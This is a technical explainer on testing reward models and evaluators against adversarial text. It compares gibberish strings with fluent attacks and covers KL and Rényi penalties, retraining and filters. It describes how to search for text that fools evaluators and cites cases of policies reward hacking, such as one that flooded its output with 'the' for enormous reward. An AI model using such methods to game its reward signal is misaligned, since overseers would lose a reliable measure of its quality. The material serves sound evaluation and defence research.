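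A tester can check whether the gibberish depends on strange tokens by repeating the search with only common words allowed. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed and colleagues ran the same kind of search and found that removing about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary made no significant difference to how well the strings matched the original prompts. They also trained a small model on children's stories, with a vocabulary of whole words, and the search still found gibberish. For example, a string beginning "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles Wee Table" stood in for a sentence about playing in the grass. This kind of gibberish can therefore work without strange tokens.

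### Cues that also work in ordinary text

An evaluator may overrate certain words or formatting wherever they appear. Suppose an answer starts at 12 points and each of these cues adds 2. If a readable answer has room for three cues and a string without grammar has room for nine, the readable answer scores 18 and the string scores 30. The 12-point gap comes from the six extra cues, even though the evaluator has no special weakness to gibberish.

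To find the cues, the tester can delete each token in turn and see how far the score falls. The tester can then add the most important tokens to ordinary answers. If bold type or an approving word raises the score of a dull answer, the gibberish has exposed an error in how the model scores ordinary language.

Deletion results need a control, because natural text can respond similarly. When Melamed and colleagues deleted single tokens, one token, often punctuation, usually mattered far more than the rest. Deleting the final full stop from the "Bee Squeak" string changed the model's output about six times as much as deleting "Bee". Natural prompts showed the same pattern.

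Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, deleted tokens one after another for as long as the model's continuation stayed exactly the same. They could shorten 73% of their 10-token gibberish prompts. About a fifth of all the tokens in the gibberish prompts were unnecessary, compared with 61% in natural prompts. A tester who can delete half of a gibberish string without changing the output has therefore not necessarily found anything odd.

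They also tried replacing each remaining token with each of 10,000 common ones. Half of the tokens had 15 or fewer substitutes that left the continuation unchanged, but the average was 303, because some could be replaced by a huge number of unrelated tokens. The tokens with few substitutes were often keywords, and their substitutes tended to be related words, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". For an evaluator, this test would help separate the tokens that raise the score from those present only because the search had to fill their positions.

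Single deletions miss cues that occur more than once. If a string contains "LOVE" five times, removing one copy may change little, so the tester should also delete all copies together. The result of deleting the end of a string is hard to interpret, as with the truncation test on TOMPA's responses. For readable text, a similar check is Tiwari and colleagues' rephrasing test, which measures how much of a gain depends on wording.

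### Gibberish with a meaning

Some strings that look like noise to people carry information that language models can use. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) shuffled the words of natural sentences and inserted exclamation marks. They then ran a search like GCG's to find strings that two 7-billion-parameter models could translate back into the original sentence. A sentence about the share price of "GoldMine Inc." became a jumble of code, symbols and word fragments that still contained "price", "Inc." and "20%".

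The researchers asked other models questions about the content of these strings. One set of questions was about invented people and companies, so the models couldn't answer from memory. The other used simple arithmetic problems. The table shows the average accuracy of five models that weren't used in the search.

| Form of the text | Invented facts | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 98% | 88% |
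| Shuffled, with symbols added | 54% | 27% |
| Optimised gibberish | 80% | 54% |

The shuffled text contained all the original words, so the search must have added something beyond keywords. Keywords still mattered, because the results were much worse when Duan and colleagues barred the original tokens from the search. In their title, they call these strings features rather than bugs, which seems fair for text explicitly optimised to preserve a meaning. A search for high reward doesn't optimise for meaning, so the strings it finds may or may not be meaningful.

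Results in *Prompts have evil twins* support the same conclusion. The best imitation of "Describe the star formation process" was a garbled string containing "stars efect". It reproduced the original prompt's effect on the model more closely than GPT-4's readable guess did (a KL divergence of 4.4 compared with 16.3). Strings optimised on Vicuna also worked on other models. GPT-4 gave the top rating to the responses for 75 of 100 strings on Gemini Pro and 36 on Claude 3 Haiku. The search started from readable guesses, so some of this transfer probably came from ordinary words that survived in the strings.

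It is less clear whether models process gibberish the same way as language. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) reports that machine-generated prompts activate different neurons from natural ones. Melamed and colleagues found that a simple classifier could tell the two apart from a few of the network's activations, even though the prompts led to similar outputs. But in most layers, setting those activations to zero impaired the processing of natural prompts about as much as gibberish, so the activations that identify gibberish are not used only for gibberish.

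Shuffling a string can give a misleading answer about whether it has a meaning. When Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled their prompts, the new continuations had almost no overlap with the originals, scoring an average of 0.03 out of 1 for gibberish and 0.02 for natural text. *Prompts have evil twins* found that nearly every natural prompt was more sensitive to order than its gibberish counterpart on Pythia models, but only a quarter were on Mistral.

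If an evaluator's score barely changes when the tester shuffles the string, the string probably works as a collection of separate cues. If the score drops sharply, the order matters, but that could be because the string has a meaning or because it matches an arbitrary pattern. Shuffling individual tokens also splits words, so the tester should shuffle whole words as well.

Asking a language model to paraphrase the string is more informative. If the paraphrase is a sensible answer and also scores well, the string's high score may have come from its content, regardless of its form. That score is still an error, because a user would prefer the readable version, but the error is in how the evaluator treats presentation.

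A language model will often produce a sensible paraphrase of anything, so the tester needs to have it paraphrase random strings too. It is best not to show the paraphraser the original prompt, because it might answer the prompt instead. But hiding the prompt may make the test too strict, since a string might have a meaning only alongside its prompt. Duan and colleagues found that a model's internal representation of a garbled text moved closer to that of the natural version once the model had also processed a related question. Running the test with and without the prompt, using random strings as a control each time, would show whether the string's meaning depends on the prompt.

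### A fluent search that stopped too early

Before interpreting a gap, the tester should put more effort into both searches. Suppose doubling the effort three times raises the best fluent score from 18 to 19.5, 20.5 and 21, and the best gibberish score from 30 to 30.5, 30.7 and 30.8. The gap shrinks from 12 to 9.8 and seems to be levelling off. If the fluent score had instead kept rising by 2 points per doubling, the original gap would mostly have reflected too little effort in the fluent search.

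Running the fluent search for longer may not help if it starts from a bad point. A language model can instead rewrite the best gibberish as readable text that keeps its most important words, and the fluent search can continue from there. If the score quickly rises much higher, the fluent search was weak and the gibberish contained many cues that also work in ordinary language. Plotting score against fluency also helps, because a gap that nearly disappears when the perplexity limit is loosened slightly is weak evidence about gibberish far from fluent text.

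### What a small gap means

A small gap can mean that both searches found large errors or that neither found any. If the best gibberish scores 31 and the best fluent text scores 30, against a reference of 15, the evaluator's errors are about as large in readable text as in gibberish, so filtering out gibberish would achieve very little. If the scores are 14 and 13, both are below the reference, and neither search found an error by this standard. The tester should therefore report both scores with the gap.

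Scores with an upper limit, such as probabilities, can hide a difference. If a classifier labels two texts positive with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99999, the scores differ by less than 0.001, but the logits are 6.9 and 11.5. Comparing logits avoids this problem. A small gap can also result from a gibberish search that got stuck, or from a fluency limit so loose that the "fluent" text is unreadable.

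### The manifold argument from image research

Researchers who study image classifiers have proposed a reason to treat the two kinds of error as different faults. Images of a given kind, such as handwritten digits, occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values. This part is called a manifold if a few properties, such as a digit's slant and thickness, determine each image. An attack can produce images that are on the manifold or off it.

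In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested this on a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. They generated images of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, rotations and other distortions. Each image had 784 pixels, but the letter, the font and a few distortion settings fully determined it.

They first ran an ordinary attack, which could change every pixel slightly. For each successful attack, they looked for the closest image their generator could produce. This was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved almost directly away from the manifold. The changes looked like random noise.

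They stayed on the manifold by changing the underlying settings instead and generating a new image from them. The attack counted only if the image's true label stayed the same, because a classifier that outputs 6 is correct if the attack has turned a 5 into a 6. Such attacks existed but were much harder to find, and they made meaningful changes, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8.

Stutz and colleagues conclude that errors on the manifold are ordinary generalisation errors. The source could have produced the misclassified images, so a large enough test set would reveal the same kind of mistake, and training on more data reduces these errors. They varied the training set from 250 to 40,000 images and found that better generalisation did not by itself affect robustness to ordinary attacks. Errors off the manifold would then be a separate fault that more data from the same source doesn't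 fix.

### How far the argument applies to text

If the same were true of text, fluent attacks would find generalisation errors and gibberish attacks would find a separate fault. More preference data of the usual kind would reduce the fluent score but not the gibberish score, so the gap would grow. A tester could check this by training evaluators on increasing amounts of data and testing each one with both kinds of attack.

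The division might not be so clean for text. A manifold has a definite boundary, and a source never produces an image outside it, but a language model gives every string some probability, so the tester has to choose where fluent text ends and gibberish begins. Likelihood also ranks some texts badly, since endless repetition gets a high probability and a readable typo gets a low one. Stutz and colleagues had a milder form of this problem with real images. When they had to learn the manifold from data, some of the "on-manifold" attacks were malformed letters that didn't really belong to it.

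The source of the training data also matters. In the image experiments, the training and test images came from the same manifold. A fluent attack on a reward model may find readable text unlike the model's preference data, such as an answer without punctuation. More data from the same source would contain little text like this, so the error may persist.

Some researchers define the manifold by a network's internal representations instead of by likelihood. *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023) describes a defence that trains a generative model on representations of normal text and moves each input onto the learned manifold before classifying it. Under this definition, a readable sentence with an unusual word could be off the manifold.

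Generalisation error is also an average over likely texts, whereas an attack searches for the worst case. A fluent attack might find an isolated sentence whose score drops sharply when one word changes. An evaluator could have many such errors and still do very well on a test set. To check whether an error is isolated, the tester can have a language model write several hundred variations of the attack text and count how many the evaluator also overrates. If it overrates a third of them, the error covers a whole style of writing, and ordinary data collection could plausibly reveal it. If it overrates almost none, the error is still technically a generalisation error, but calling it that isn't very useful.

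### What gibberish costs a policy

An error in the reward affects training only if the policy can produce text that triggers it. Developers often train a policy to maximise its average reward minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the original language model. The penalty discourages text that the original model would rarely write. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether this penalty is enough to stop a policy from exploiting errors in the reward.

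They found that the answer depends on how quickly extreme scores become rare in the original model's output. A distribution has a light tail if the probability of a score above $t$ falls at least exponentially as $t$ rises, and a heavy tail if it falls more slowly. With a heavy tail, some policy can achieve any average reward at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, yet be no more useful than the original model. With a light tail, a limited KL divergence allows only a limited gain in reward.

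Suppose a policy makes scores above $t$ happen with probability $10/t$, which raises the average reward by at least 10. The cost depends on how rare these scores were to begin with:

| Chance of a score above $t$ | Cost at $t$ = 1,000 | Cost at $t$ = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $1/t^3$ (heavy tail) | 0.15 nats | 0.002 nats |
| $e^{-t}$ (light tail) | 9.9 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the policy can keep the gain while shrinking the penalty toward zero by producing outputs with ever rarer and higher scores. This doesn't reduce the penalty with the light tail, because the higher scores are too improbable.

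More encouragingly, Kwa and colleagues also prove that relaxing the KL penalty leads to ever higher true quality if the reward is a text's true quality plus a light-tailed error that is independent of quality. They acknowledge that real errors are probably not independent of quality. These theorems show which policies exist, but training may not find them.

They demonstrated the problem in a training run with an artificial error, a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. The policy first wrote reasonable text with more "the"s than usual. Later, it filled its output with them and its reward exceeded a billion, even though the penalty adjusted automatically to keep the KL divergence near a small target.

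### A gibberish string priced in nats

Kwa and colleagues first used sampling to test whether real reward models have heavy-tailed scores. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens on a reward model based on Pythia 1.4B and on the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They also scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat on Starling. The scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except for random tokens on Starling, where the result was unclear. The researchers give more weight to the Llama texts, since a developer would start training from a chatbot rather than from random tokens.

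A sample of 16,000 gives little information about events rarer than one in 16,000, so they also searched for high-scoring text on Starling with an accelerated version of GCG. The best string scored 2.24 and had a log-probability of −1,339.7 under Llama.

Suppose a policy writes this string 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. If $\alpha$ is the share of the time and $q$ is Llama's probability for the string, the KL divergence is about

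$$\alpha\log\frac{\alpha}{q} = 0.01 \times (-4.6 + 1339.7) \approx 13.35 \text{ nats}.$$

The average reward rises by only about 0.026. Both results match those in the paper, but the printed formulas seem to contain sign errors. The KL divergence formula subtracts 1,339.7 instead of adding it, which would give −13.44, and a KL divergence can't be negative. The reward formula multiplies 0.01 by 2.2377 − 0.3329, which gives 0.019. The paper's figure of 0.0257 follows if Llama's average reward was −0.3329, which makes the difference 2.5706.

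That is a very inefficient use of 13.35 nats. With the same amount, a policy could always write answers from the highest-scoring 1 in 630,000 of Llama's own output. If scores are normally distributed, these answers are all more than 4.6 standard deviations above average.

The search used a length of 133 tokens. If the final string had that length, its negative log-probability under the language model was about 10.1 nats per token. Choosing tokens uniformly at random from Llama's 32,000 would give 10.4, so the string was almost as unlikely under the model as random noise.

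As a rough rule, frequently writing a particular string is worthwhile for the policy only if the extra reward exceeds $\beta$ times the string's negative log-probability. Here the extra reward is 2.57 points and the negative log-probability is 1,339.7 nats. Their ratio is 0.0019, so $\beta$ would have to be below about 0.002.

### Higher rewards and heavier tails

Kwa and colleagues' search considered only three candidate tokens per position, and they say a stronger search might find higher scores. Later attacks on other models found them. TOMPA's gibberish outscored GPT-5's answers by up to 26 points on average. Scores on different reward models aren't comparable, but a policy would clearly benefit more from such a string than from one that gains 2.57 points on Starling.

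TOMPA's gain may also require less probable text. At 10 nats per token, a 2,048-token string has a negative log-probability of about 20,500 nats, so a gain of 26 points is 0.0013 points per nat, slightly lower than on Starling. But TOMPA's strings are repetitive, and repeated text is more probable. At an average of 1 nat per token, the gain would be 0.013 points per nat. Measuring the log-probability of these strings under an ordinary chatbot would show which estimate is closer.

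Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in probability more severely. For a new policy $P$ and an original model $Q$, the version of order 2 is

$$D_2(P\|Q) = \log \sum_x \frac{P(x)^2}{Q(x)}.$$

For the policy that writes the Starling string 1% of the time, this comes to about 1,330 nats, a hundred times the KL divergence. Using an extremely unlikely string only rarely therefore no longer keeps the divergence small. The researchers prove that a limit on Rényi divergence also limits the gain in reward, even for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards.

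They also trained policies with each penalty. They note that open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they made the tails heavier by raising scores to powers of up to 10. With the KL penalty, the training reward kept rising while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties, the stronger model's score was much more stable. Part of this difference may come from penalty strength, because they gave both penalties the same weight and Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than KL divergence.

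Another experiment combined the penalties with a TOMPA attack. Again, the KL-penalised policy's reward kept rising while a separate reward model's score eventually fell, and the Rényi-penalised policies were steadier. The attack scrambles the tokens before scoring, so a penalty that keeps the policy's own output close to normal language doesn't make the scored text readable. The result therefore doesn't show that a KL penalty would fail to prevent gibberish in ordinary training. The separate reward model was also scoring gibberish, and it may be no more reliable on such text than the target.

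### Training close to a language model

In ordinary training with a KL penalty, the evaluator's errors on readable text are usually a greater danger than its errors on gibberish. When a whole style of writing earns undeserved reward, the policy can exploit it without learning to produce one exact string. If 5% of the original model's answers begin with a bold heading, always beginning that way adds only log 20, or 3.0 nats, of KL divergence. The fluent score and the probability of the style that produces it therefore matter more here than the gap.

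Gibberish becomes a concern if the penalty is weak, if the reward for it is enormous, or if the policy can reach it through a series of small changes that each increase the reward. The last of these happened in the run with the word "the", where the policy began by slightly overusing a very common word and ended up producing nonsense.

### Picking the best of several answers

When a developer samples $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, only errors that occur in the language model's own answers can do harm. A type of answer that the model writes once in 1,000 times will appear in about 6% of sets of 64. The Starling string would take around $10^{582}$ samples to appear. For this use, a tester can ignore such gibberish and should look at the highest-scoring answers in a large ordinary sample.

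The effect of this selection still depends on how heavy the tail of the error is. Kwa and colleagues simulated it with up to 65,536 samples. When the error was normally distributed, the true quality of the selected answer kept rising. For most of the heavy-tailed errors they tried, it peaked at around 100 to 1,000 samples and then fell. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that the reward can grow only slowly with $n$, but their bound is looser for heavier tails. Going from 16 to 1,024 samples multiplies the bound's main term by 1.6 for a normal distribution and by 6.25 for one of their heavy-tailed examples. Nor does a limit on the reward guarantee that the answer is good.

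### Training a generator through the score's gradient

A developer can also train a text generator by passing the evaluator's gradient into the generator's weights. If nothing in the objective keeps the output close to a language model, this is effectively the gibberish search, except that it optimizes the generator's weights instead of a single string. The gibberish score is then the relevant warning, and a large gap means that the generator can score much higher with unreadable text than with readable text.

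If the generator starts as a language model, it may first find readable text that the evaluator misjudges, and a short training run may end before it reaches gibberish. If it feeds mixtures of tokens to the evaluator during training, it can also exploit inputs that correspond to no text, so even the best gibberish string may not show the full extent of the problem.

### Scoring text from strangers

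Someone who submits text to a spam filter or an automated grader faces no penalty for unlikely words, so weaknesses to gibberish and to fluent attacks both matter. Gibberish is a particular risk when nobody reads the submissions and one string works on many inputs, because people can copy the string without knowing how to run a search. When a person reads the text or a perplexity filter rejects most gibberish, the fluent attack's score better indicates what an attacker can still achieve.

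Keeping the evaluator's weights secret offers only partial protection, because an attacker can search for adversarial text on a similar public model and submit that. In *Prompts have evil twins*, strings found on larger Pythia models worked well on smaller ones, but transfer from smaller to larger models was worse. If evaluators behave the same way, a small private model would be more exposed than a large one. A tester can measure a private evaluator's exposure by attacking a few public models and scoring the resulting texts on the evaluator, counting gibberish and fluent text separately.

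## Retraining the evaluator and testing it again

A tester who has fooled an evaluator with both gibberish and fluent text can retrain it on one kind and then attack it again with both. If training on gibberish also stops the fluent attack, the two kinds of error probably have a common cause. If the training stops only the gibberish attack, they may have separate causes.

In the invented example below, a tester retrained a reward model in three ways and ran new searches on each version. The numbers are the best scores found, relative to a good reference answer.

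| Training data | Best gibberish | Best fluent text |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs only | +15 | +3 |
| Original pairs and gibberish attacks | −8 | +3 |
| Original pairs and fluent attacks | +4 | −2 |

Adding gibberish to the training data left the fluent attack as strong as before. The two attacks may still exploit some of the same faults, because the model could have learned to give anything unreadable a low score while still overrating the same cues in readable text. In the last row, training on fluent attacks lowered the best gibberish score by 11 points, so much of that score probably came from cues that also work in ordinary prose.

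The version trained on the original pairs serves as a control, because any retraining changes the weights and so changes which texts score well. The tester also has to put all three versions' scores on one scale, for example by dividing each version's scores by the standard deviation of its scores on ordinary answers. If the gibberish's lead falls from 12 points to 6 but the spread of ordinary scores also halves, the retraining has not fixed the problem.

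### The case for training on fluent text

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) argued in *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages* that unfluent text makes poor training data. Such text lies off the manifold of real sentences, so a classifier can learn to label it correctly without changing its decisions about real sentences, whereas training on fluent attacks forces it to change those decisions.

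Their own attack, MHA, proposes changing one word at a time. It scores each text by multiplying the text's probability under a language model by the classifier's probability for a wrong label. If MHA is equally likely to propose a change and its reversal, it accepts any change that raises this product, and it has a 0.4 probability of accepting a change that cuts the product to 40% of its old value. One version of MHA also uses the classifier's gradient to shortlist words.

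The researchers compared MHA with a genetic attack, which keeps a population of edited texts and uses a language model only to filter them. They took a small recurrent network that labels film reviews, retrained it on the examples from each attack, and then ran all the attacks again. The table gives the success rates in percent.

| Examples added to training | Genetic attack | MHA | MHA with gradient |
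|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7 | 98.7 | 99.9 |
| Genetic attack | 93.8 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| MHA | 93.0 | 95.7 | 99.7 |
| MHA with gradient | 92.4 | 97.5 | 100.0 |

The results fit the argument, since training on the genetic attack's examples gave no protection against MHA, while training on MHA's examples weakened the genetic attack at least as much as training on its own examples did. But the effects are small, and every attack still succeeded more than 92% of the time. The genetic attack's reviews were also not gibberish, with an average perplexity of 421, compared with 386 for MHA and 375 for MHA's gradient-based version.

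Fluent attacks also carry a risk that gibberish doesn't, because a fluent edit can change the correct label. In one example, the premise described a man with a microphone in front of his mouth. MHA changed "near his mouth" to "near his car" in the hypothesis, and the classifier correctly switched from "entailment" to "neutral". Training on the edited hypothesis with its old label would teach the classifier a mistake, so people should check fluent attacks before a tester adds them to the training data.

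### Training classifiers on gibberish

Howe and colleagues retrained much larger classifiers on GCG's gibberish suffixes. In each round, they attacked 200 training texts using the classifier's current weights and added the results to a pool. They then trained the classifier on 1,000 texts, some from the pool and some unaltered. They raised the number of GCG steps from 8 to 64 during training because an attack of fixed strength eventually stopped working.

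On several tasks, GCG's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds of retraining, and accuracy on ordinary text stayed the same or improved. Making a classifier bigger was a much less reliable defence. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time, but on spam, one model was easier to fool than another that was one-fiftieth its size. Larger models needed fewer attack examples to reach the same robustness, though training them took more computation. At every size tested, doubling the computation for both attack and defence favoured the attacker.

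The training also protected the classifiers against BEAST, which uses likelier tokens. Both attacks add their text at the end, however, so this may not be evidence of a common cause. When the researchers moved GCG's tokens to the beginning, the training gave no model reliable protection, although the larger ones were fairly robust to tokens inserted 90% of the way through. The classifiers may therefore have partly learned to discount whatever comes after the real text. BEAST's suffixes are also only partly readable. One begins "Talk to me seriously" and ends in fragments such as "Koelcomosevski-gun".

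Training on random tokens would take much less compute, but it didn't work well. It reduced GCG's success rate on small models from above 95% to below 75%, and it helped larger models less. Training a large classifier on random tokens doesn't seem to protect it much against the specific gibberish that a search finds.

### Training reward models on gradient swaps

The closest published test on reward models is by Tamber and colleagues, who retrained their 3-billion-parameter model in several ways and attacked every version with the same set of searches. To train on gradient swaps, they made an edited copy $\tilde y$ of each response $y$ and added a penalty whenever the copy scored higher:

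$$w \cdot \max\big(0,\ r(x,\tilde y) - r(x,y)\big)^2.$$

If the swaps raise a response's score from 4 to 6, the penalty is $4w$. If they lower the score, there is no penalty. A larger weight $w$ makes the training stronger.

The table shows how often each attack made a rejected response outscore the good one, with the average number of steps in brackets. A failed attack counts as 512 steps.

| Training | Gradient swaps | Masked-language-model swaps | Random typos |
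|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 93.3% (98) |
| Gradient swaps, medium | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 73.7% (226) |
| Gradient swaps, strong | 42.0% (382) | 89.7% (140) | 30.3% (403) |
| Inserted sentences, medium | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 85.0% (163) |
| Inserted sentences, strong | 93.0% (126) | 98.0% (68) | 84.7% (169) |

Training on gradient swaps gave the model some protection against the more readable swaps from a masked language model. Strong training nearly tripled the number of steps the attack took, from 49 to 140. Success rates hardly fell, but they are a less useful measure here because those swaps succeeded so often to begin with.

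The researchers also trained versions of the evaluator by inserting unrelated but readable sentences into responses and penalising any rise in score. This training involved no swaps, yet at medium strength it raised the number of masked-language-model swaps needed to 74, almost the same as the 76 after training on gradient swaps. The extra protection at medium strength may therefore come from adversarial training in general. Strong training on gradient swaps did much better than strong training on inserted sentences, 140 steps against 68, which is better evidence that gradient swaps and masked-language-model swaps exploit some of the same errors.

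No version was trained on masked-language-model swaps, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether training on these readable attacks protects against gibberish, which would be more informative than the reverse. Training on inserted sentences comes closest, and at medium strength it raised the number of gradient swaps needed from 94 to 142. Training the model to give paraphrases similar scores helped less. After strong training on gradient swaps, average accuracy on two benchmarks of ordinary preference data fell only slightly, from 63.3% to 62.8%.

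### Repairs that use readable attacks

Bukharin and colleagues used the answers found by Adv-RM, their attack based on disagreement between two reward models, to repair the reward model it had attacked. They paired each of these answers with an ordinary chatbot answer that the model had scored above average, and marked the ordinary answer as better. The attack succeeded so reliably that no one had to label the pairs. They added about 1,000 pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

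The repair also helped in ordinary training. A policy trained on the repaired model kept improving on the initial chatbot for two to three times as many steps as one trained on a conventional reward model. After that, it began reward hacking, earning more reward while its answers got worse. The reward model's RewardBench score rose only from 83.3 to 84.0, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have missed most of the improvement.

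Performance was best with around 1,000 pairs of attack data and declined with more, which the researchers attribute to a lack of variety in the attacks. A simpler method, which adds answers to unrelated prompts as bad examples, was also competitive, so some of the benefit may come from showing the model clearly bad answers of any kind. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for conventional training.

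Each round rightly tested the new weights with a new attack, but it was always the same kind of attack. Adv-RM could also stop working because both reward models had come to make the same mistakes. Bukharin and colleagues didn't test the repaired model on token-level gibberish, and Zhang and colleagues leave training on TOMPA's gibberish to future work, so the effect of either repair on the other kind of attack is unknown.

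*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) uses controlled decoding to find readable answers that the reward model scores wrongly. A language model writes an answer one token at a time, and the search chooses each token from the model's most likely candidates. To find bad answers with high scores, the search uses a language model trained to prefer bad answers and picks the token with the highest sum of reward and weighted log-probability. To find good answers with low scores, it uses a well-behaved model and picks tokens that give low reward. The printed formula for this second search adds the log-probability to a quantity being minimised, which would favour unlikely tokens. Subtracting it would match the stated purpose of keeping the text fluent.

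They attacked only the 5% of training pairs on which the reward model had the lowest loss, because earlier work suggested that these pairs influence training the most. Each pair can yield two new ones, one with a changed good answer and one with a changed bad answer, so one dataset grew by about 10%, from 42,537 pairs to 46,790. Accuracy on 512 ordinary test pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on this dataset (about 3 pairs) and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another (about 9 pairs).

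For the retest, a language model edited the test responses in four ways: adding padding, capitalising harmful words, repeating harmful phrases and misspelling harmful words. The repaired models lost less accuracy than the originals on average, though they did slightly worse on capitalisation. These edits differ from the training attacks, so the improvement isn't just memorisation. But the edits weren't found by searching for text that exploits the new weights, so the retest gives little evidence about the worst remaining errors on readable text, and none about gibberish.

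*HARVE* (2026) describes a repair that needs no retraining. It finds directions in the network's internal state that are associated with undeserved reward and removes them from the layer that computes the score. This improved robustness on eight reward models and worked better than fine-tuning. Running a gibberish search before and after this edit would be an easy way to test whether gibberish attacks and other undeserved rewards have a common cause, because the rest of the network stays the same.

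### Why replaying old attacks proves little

The simplest retest is to score the old attack texts again, but their scores would probably fall even if retraining hadn't fixed the weakness. Those texts were optimised against one particular set of weights. About a third of Song, Rush and Shmatikov's gibberish texts failed on an unrepaired copy of BERT trained with a different random seed. If the old texts were also in the new training data, the evaluator may simply have memorised them.

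Testing with a weak new search can be just as misleading. Tamber and colleagues trained a retriever to withstand random typos, then attacked it with two sizes of search. The smaller search scored up to 8,192 edited texts per attack and succeeded 9% of the time, while the larger scored up to 131,072 and succeeded 78% of the time. On the original retriever, the rates were 72% and nearly 100%. Judged by the smaller search alone, the retraining looks almost completely effective, even though most of the attacks that search missed were still possible.

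### A retest that readers can judge

A convincing retest would include these steps:

1. Train four versions of the evaluator from the same starting point, using the original data alone, with gibberish attacks, with fluent attacks, and with both. Use the same number of attack examples in each of the last three, and repeat the training with several random seeds.
2. Run new gibberish and fluent searches on each version, with the same prompts, text lengths and number of evaluator calls. Start some of the runs from the old attack texts.
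3. Score random tokens and shuffled copies of the best gibberish on each version.
4. Measure each version's accuracy on ordinary text.
5. Have people, or a second evaluator that played no part in the searches or the training, judge the best fluent texts.

At least one search in the new test should work without the gradient. After Tamber and colleagues' medium-strength training on gradient swaps, random typos succeeded 73.7% of the time, compared with 68.3% for gradient swaps. Training can make the gradient less useful for finding errors without removing those errors, and a tester who relied on the gradient alone would then overestimate how much the training had fixed.

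The ordinary text should include good writing that looks odd, such as computer code, dialect and messages without punctuation. Code fragments are common in the gibberish that fools reward models, so a model trained to reject that gibberish might also mark down correct programs. An average over a standard benchmark could hide this.

The number of attempts limits what a tester can conclude when a search finds no successful attacks. If the search fails on all of 100 independently chosen prompts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, and that figure applies only to the search the tester ran.

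Training a policy is a useful final test of a reward model because it is another new search, and the one that matters most in practice. Tamber and colleagues trained policies on their 8-billion-parameter reward model before and after a repair that combined several kinds of attack. With the stronger of two KL penalties, a language-model judge preferred answers from the policy trained on the repaired model in 46% of comparisons and answers from the other policy in 40%. With the weaker penalty, the split was 46% to 43%. Policies trained on the repaired model also stayed closer to the original chatbot. These results don't show which kinds of attack in the repair helped.

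### What filters and ensembles can replace

A perplexity filter can replace training on gibberish if the evaluator only scores text that passes the filter. The filter doesn't change the evaluator, so it can't harm accuracy on the text it lets through, but it will reject some good text. Repetitive gibberish may still get past it, as many of the natural semantic collisions did.

An attacker who knows about the filter can limit the search to text that passes it, which turns a gibberish attack into a fluent one. The tester should therefore attack the filter and the evaluator together. If the tester has already plotted score against perplexity, the best score at the filter's limit is roughly what an attacker can still achieve.

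An ensemble averages the scores of several evaluators, which reduces errors that only one of them makes. In the previous section's example, the string scored 15 points above the reference on the attacked copy of the evaluator but averaged 2.2 points below it across all five copies, so an ensemble of the five would rank the string below the reference. Averaging would not correct a mistake that all five copies made. A new search on the average score could also find other strings that most of the copies score too highly, so an ensemble needs the same retest as a single evaluator.

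Some ensembles also subtract a penalty when their members disagree. This penalty can add noise to the scores a policy receives most often, because disagreement poorly predicts the quality of ordinary answers. In Bukharin and colleagues' synthetic experiments, the repaired reward model did at least as well as ensembles with and without the penalty.
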